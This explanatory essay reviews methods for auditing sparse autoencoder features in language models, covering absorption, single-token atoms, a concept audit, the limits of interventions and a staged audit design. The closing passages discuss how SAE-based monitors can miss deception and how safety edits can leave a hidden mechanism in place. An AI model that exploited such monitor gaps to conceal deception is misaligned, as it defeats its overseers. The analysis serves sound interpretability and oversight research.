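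Spelling makes a good test because we know which letter each word starts with. Chanin and colleagues used it to measure how often absorption keeps an atom from activating when it should. They trained 26 linear probes, one per letter, on activations from Gemma 2 2B. In each SAE, they took the atom whose encoder row was closest to each probe. No SAE matched the probes' F1. The letter atoms tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active atoms per input, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

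One SAE had an atom for "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most S words but not on *short*, which activated a separate atom for that word. The *short* atom's cosine with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main atom's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

Switching off the *short* atom harmed the model's spelling of the word far more than switching off any other atom. The effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the atom that lay along the probe before switching the atom off. The probe's direction therefore affected the model's spelling here, which neither the cosine nor the probe's accuracy could have shown.

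They turned this case into a measurement:

1. Find the atom, or small group of atoms, that best identifies the letter. Add another atom to the group only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which the whole group is inactive.
3. For each of these words, find the atom whose removal most reduces the model's score for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if that atom has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next atom's by at least 1 unit of the score.
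5. Divide the count by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

The cosine condition is weak. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, roughly one in nine random directions would meet it, so the result depends mainly on the ablation.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including SAEs for Llama and Qwen models, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The true rates are probably higher, because the method ignores cases where several atoms share the absorbed feature or the main atom is weakly active. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the text and changing the original position has little effect. It also needs a probe for the parent feature, which is easy to train for spelling but may not be for deception.

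### Using words as known features

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched 3.9 million atoms from six models for those that respond to a single word. It found 364 in GPT-2 small, 91% of them in the first layer. These make up 0.12% of the atoms across all 12 layers, so this test covers very few atoms. The paper reports 1.48% because it divides by the number of atoms in one layer.

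The single-word atoms had an average cosine of 0.67 with the embedding of their word. Other atoms had an average cosine of 0.39 with the embedding of the word that activated them most. Random directions in a space of this size would have cosines near zero, so an atom can have a cosine well above chance without being specific to a word. An auditor should therefore compare an atom's cosine with those of other atoms as well as those of random directions.

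The cosines fell in deeper layers. By then, the model has had more layers in which to change how it represents the word, so a low cosine there doesn't show that the SAE missed anything.

Cho and colleagues also worked in the other direction, choosing atoms by their alignment with an embedding and then checking their activity. In LlamaScope, a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, all 2,872 of the chosen atoms were active on the matching word at least once in 4,096 passages. So none was completely silent, unlike some aligned atoms in the toy audit described earlier. But a single activation gives almost no information about how often an atom misses its word.

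### An audit of 83 concepts

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the source of that toy audit, also tested a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small. For each of 83 concepts, from geography to beekeeping, Bal wrote eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that did not. The difference between the average activations on the two sets served as the concept's known direction. Because such estimates are rough, Bal lowered the cosine required for a match from 0.9 to 0.5.

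Only 7 of the 83 concepts had a match, and one of the seven atoms was never active when its concept was present. That one in seven is the 14% in the paper's abstract. Even if the seven were a random sample, one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.4% to 58%. Also, with only eight prompts, an atom that is active on a fifth of a concept's inputs has a 17% chance of being inactive on all of them.

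The 76 concepts without a match might reflect a poor SAE or poor direction estimates. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length s to the activation, and each prompt also activates about 16 other features of the same strength, nearly perpendicular to one another and different from prompt to prompt. Averaging eight prompts leaves a remainder from these other features with squared length 2s², and the difference between two such averages leaves one with squared length 4s². The estimated direction then has a cosine of about 1/√5, or 0.45, with the true one, so an atom pointing exactly along the feature would fail the 0.5 threshold.

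The audit also found atoms that each matched several concepts. The abstract refers to a handful of atoms matching "dozens" of unrelated concepts, but the results list four atoms that were the best match for 8, 5, 5 and 4 concepts, 22 in total. Since only seven concepts passed the threshold, at least 15 of these matches were below it. One atom was closest to astronomy, cryptography, law and five other concepts, with some cosines positive and others negative, and absolute values between 0.30 and 0.70. The same few atoms recurred in batches of 33, 48 and 83 concepts.

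Bal suggests that the SAE may have too few separate directions for these concepts, but leaves open whether the cause is the SAE or the estimated directions. The mixture of signs is expected if activations vary greatly along one direction unrelated to the concepts. With only eight prompts per average, some estimates would shift one way along that direction by chance and others the opposite way, and the atom nearest that direction would match them all. An auditor could check this by removing the direction from the activations and repeating the search.

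Switching off a matched atom typically changed the model's scores for its concept's words 1.63 times as much as its scores for the other concepts. The 95% interval, 0.05 to 5.34, includes 1, the ratio that would mean no specific effect. Seven matches are therefore too few to tell whether these atoms affect their own concepts more than others.

### What interventions add

Ablation removes an atom's contribution from an activation, and steering adds one. Running the rest of the model on the changed activation then shows how later layers respond, which activations alone can't show. For example, Cho and colleagues found that in 178 of 208 layers tested, removing a single-word atom lowered the model's score for that word more than removing a comparable atom did.

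An intervention still can't distinguish the nested story from the exclusive one. In the nested story, a later layer can detect an initial S by computing x · v₁, where v₁ is the parent's direction. In the exclusive story, the layer has to add the coefficients of two features, one for *short* and one for all other S words. With the right weights, this sum also equals x · v₁ for every x in the plane. In both stories, subtracting v₁ from the activation for *short* therefore removes the information that the word starts with S.

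An auditor could define features as the directions that later layers read, and then prefer the nested story because it needs only one such direction, but that preference would come from the definition rather than the experiment.

Several 2026 papers make related objections. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarise theirs as "Validation is not identification". They point out that attributing behaviour to an SAE's atoms assumes that the SAE has found the model's own features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them. It also assumes that the features have no simpler parts, that each atom stands for one concept, and that the SAE includes every feature that matters.

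Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They report the same result for 30 papers, but for those the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not show whether a paper had such a section.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If changing an activation makes a model refuse more often under the tested conditions, it doesn't follow that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that researchers can firmly establish an effect without knowing what the representation means.

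An intervention can even create the effect it measures. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a known counterexample in which the activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output but is 0 on every natural input. Suppose a researcher takes an input without the concept and copies in the component along (1, 1)/√2 from an input with the concept. The activation changes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the output changes because the second number is no longer zero. Copying the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

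Part of an activation can thus have a larger effect than the whole. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, the other part, along (1, −1)/√2, has an equal and opposite effect. On one published benchmark, a method that learns which direction to copy scored a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. Most of these excesses disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the effect of the whole instead of rewarding it for a larger one. So a larger effect is not by itself better evidence.

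An auditor who tests thousands of atoms and reports the one with the largest effect on the output introduces a bias similar to the one that would arise if training rewarded atoms for that effect. Ordinary SAE training doesn't do so.

Interventions on one place at a time have another blind spot. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider two components, where the output b of the second depends on the output a of the first through b = ma + c. Changing the first component moves both outputs along this line. Changing the second leaves a at its original value a₀. Now add to any theory of the model the term

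(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

This term is zero in every such experiment, so both theories fit the results equally well, but they predict different results when someone changes both components at once. If the theories are all cubic polynomials, changing one component at a time can't detect 30% of the dimensions along which they can differ when there are two components, and 71% when there are five.

The interaction may be small in practice. When Kadu and colleagues changed both components in a well-studied part of GPT-2 small, changing the first typically altered the effect of the second by only 2.6%. They regard the result as exploratory, but it shows that an auditor can test for interactions instead of assuming there are none.

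The absence of an effect can also mislead. When Cho and colleagues removed a single-word atom in the LlamaScope SAEs and tried to read the word from the same layer, the word's rank stayed within twice its original value for 96% to 98% of the atoms. This suggests that other atoms carried the same information. For most of the SAEs trained on Gemma models, the figure was between 62% and 71%. The two groups of SAEs were trained on different language models, so the SAEs may not be the cause of the difference.

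### How far a sample extends

Suppose an auditor draws 83 features at random, tests each one perfectly and finds no failures. If the failure rate in the population is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁸³. That probability falls below 5% when p exceeds 3.5%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3.5%. (The common approximation 3/n, where n is the number of features tested, gives 3.6%.) To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need to test 299 features without finding a failure, and to lower it to 0.1%, 2,995.

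Bal's 83 concepts don't support this kind of calculation, because they are not a random sample and most had no matching atom. Even a random sample of concepts would come from a list someone wrote, and the limit would apply only to that list. If the list covered half of the model's features, up to 52% of all the features could still be failures, because the other half would be untested.

An auditor does have a complete list of the SAE's atoms, so they can sample atoms at random and test whether their descriptions are accurate. This would give a valid upper limit on the share of atoms with wrong descriptions, but the auditor would learn nothing about features for which the SAE has no atom.

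The inputs raise the same problem. Suppose the atom for "starts with S" fails to fire on one word that makes up 1% of the S words in the text. A random sample of 83 S words has a 43% chance of not including that word. Absorption tends to leave such gaps. Testing every S word would find the gap, but this is possible only because spelling has a complete list of cases.

### An audit that states its claims

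Each step below supports a limited claim. An auditor who stops early can still report the claims from the completed steps.

| Step | Test | Claim if the atom passes |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Compare atoms with a known direction and estimate that direction's error | This atom lies close to the estimated direction |
| Support | Measure the same atom's precision and recall on new labelled inputs | This atom tracks the label on inputs of this kind |
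| Random comparison | Repeat the search with shuffled labels and with random atoms | The match is better than a search of this size finds by chance |
| Calibration | Plant features and repeat the earlier steps on them | The audit detects the planted kinds of failure at a measured rate |
| Intervention | Switch the atom off and on, with controls | Changing this atom changes this output on the tested inputs |

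The auditor should fix the atom and its cutoff before testing support. The labelled inputs should include hard cases, such as texts that contain the words that usually accompany a concept but not the concept itself. As Bal notes, checking whether an atom is ever active takes one pass through the encoder, so it makes sense to do this before any compute-intensive intervention.

The random controls should resemble the atom under test. Cho and colleagues used controls whose activation strength was within a factor of two of the tested atom's. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search is just as important, especially when there are only a few prompts.

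An auditor can use planted features to test whether the audit itself works. The auditor adds a chosen vector to the activations of chosen inputs, retrains the SAE, and then estimates the vector's direction as if it were unknown, using eight prompts with the vector and eight without. This would show how far such estimates usually are from the true direction. If they were typically 60° away, the auditor could conclude little about the SAE from the 76 unmatched concepts in GPT-2 small.

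The planted features should be as rare and as strong as the features of interest seem to be, and some should be nested to test whether the audit detects absorption. But this kind of planting can't calibrate the intervention step, because later layers haven't learned to use the added vectors.

In an intervention, the edit should change only the atom. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the change in the atom's contribution to the original activation:

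x′ = x + (c′ⱼ − cⱼ)aⱼ

Here cⱼ is the atom's coefficient and c′ⱼ is the new value. Replacing x with the edited reconstruction would also remove everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, mixing the effect of that loss with the effect of the edit. The new value should occur naturally, and the auditor should compare the result with that of copying the whole activation. If a claim involves two atoms, the auditor should also change both together.

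Atoms intended for monitoring need the ablation test, and atoms intended for steering need the steering test, because some atoms in the toy audit passed only one of the two.

### Whether there are true features to find

Passing every step would still not show that the atom is one of the model's true features, and some researchers doubt that a model has a unique set of them. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. Atoms from the larger SAE also broke down into combinations of atoms from the smaller one. Lin and Liu take this to show that SAEs don't recover the model's own set of features. That conclusion is reasonable, but the results don't show that the model has no such set, because a small SAE would miss features even if the set were unique.

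Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that any set of experiments leaves a group of explanations that fit equally well, so researchers should ask which explanations their experiments can tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same until a magnet is brought near. A new kind of experiment may reveal existing structure, but no experiment guarantees that nothing remains hidden.

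If so, it may be better to judge SAEs by what people can do with them. Gao and colleagues write that the goal is to find features useful for applications, not just to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. A sufficiently large SAE could reconstruct everything with one active atom per input, and we would learn nothing from it. Makelov and colleagues test whether an SAE gives precise control over a task, regardless of what its atoms are.

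Usefulness is a hard standard to meet. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark for controlling the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. Steering along a simple difference between average activations scored 84.5, and a version that used an SAE scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE's atoms may not explain the gap. The comparison still shows why an SAE should be compared with a simple method as well as scored on its own.

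Judging by use works well for positive claims. For example, someone who claims that an atom can switch a model's answers into French can demonstrate it. It is much harder to support the claim that a model is *not* representing deception on some input, because this assumes that if it were, an SAE atom would be active and somebody would recognise it. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that, because of absorption, an inactive atom should not be treated as a sign that the information is absent. Chanin and colleagues raise the same concern about tracking bias or deceptive behaviour.

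This difficulty arises whether or not true features are unique. Several dictionaries might describe the same activations equally well, and a monitor built on any of them could still miss deception. One could judge the monitor by testing it on known cases of deception. If it caught all 83 cases in a random sample, the 3.5% limit would still allow it to miss about 350 of the next 10,000 similar cases. The test would set no limit on misses for kinds of deception that nobody had thought to include.

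Removing a behaviour raises the same problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that an edit trained to suppress a behaviour might work through a route the model doesn't normally use for that behaviour, leaving the original route in place. They have not tested this on safety edits. If it happens, a model could not show the behaviour in any test and still have the mechanism that produced it.
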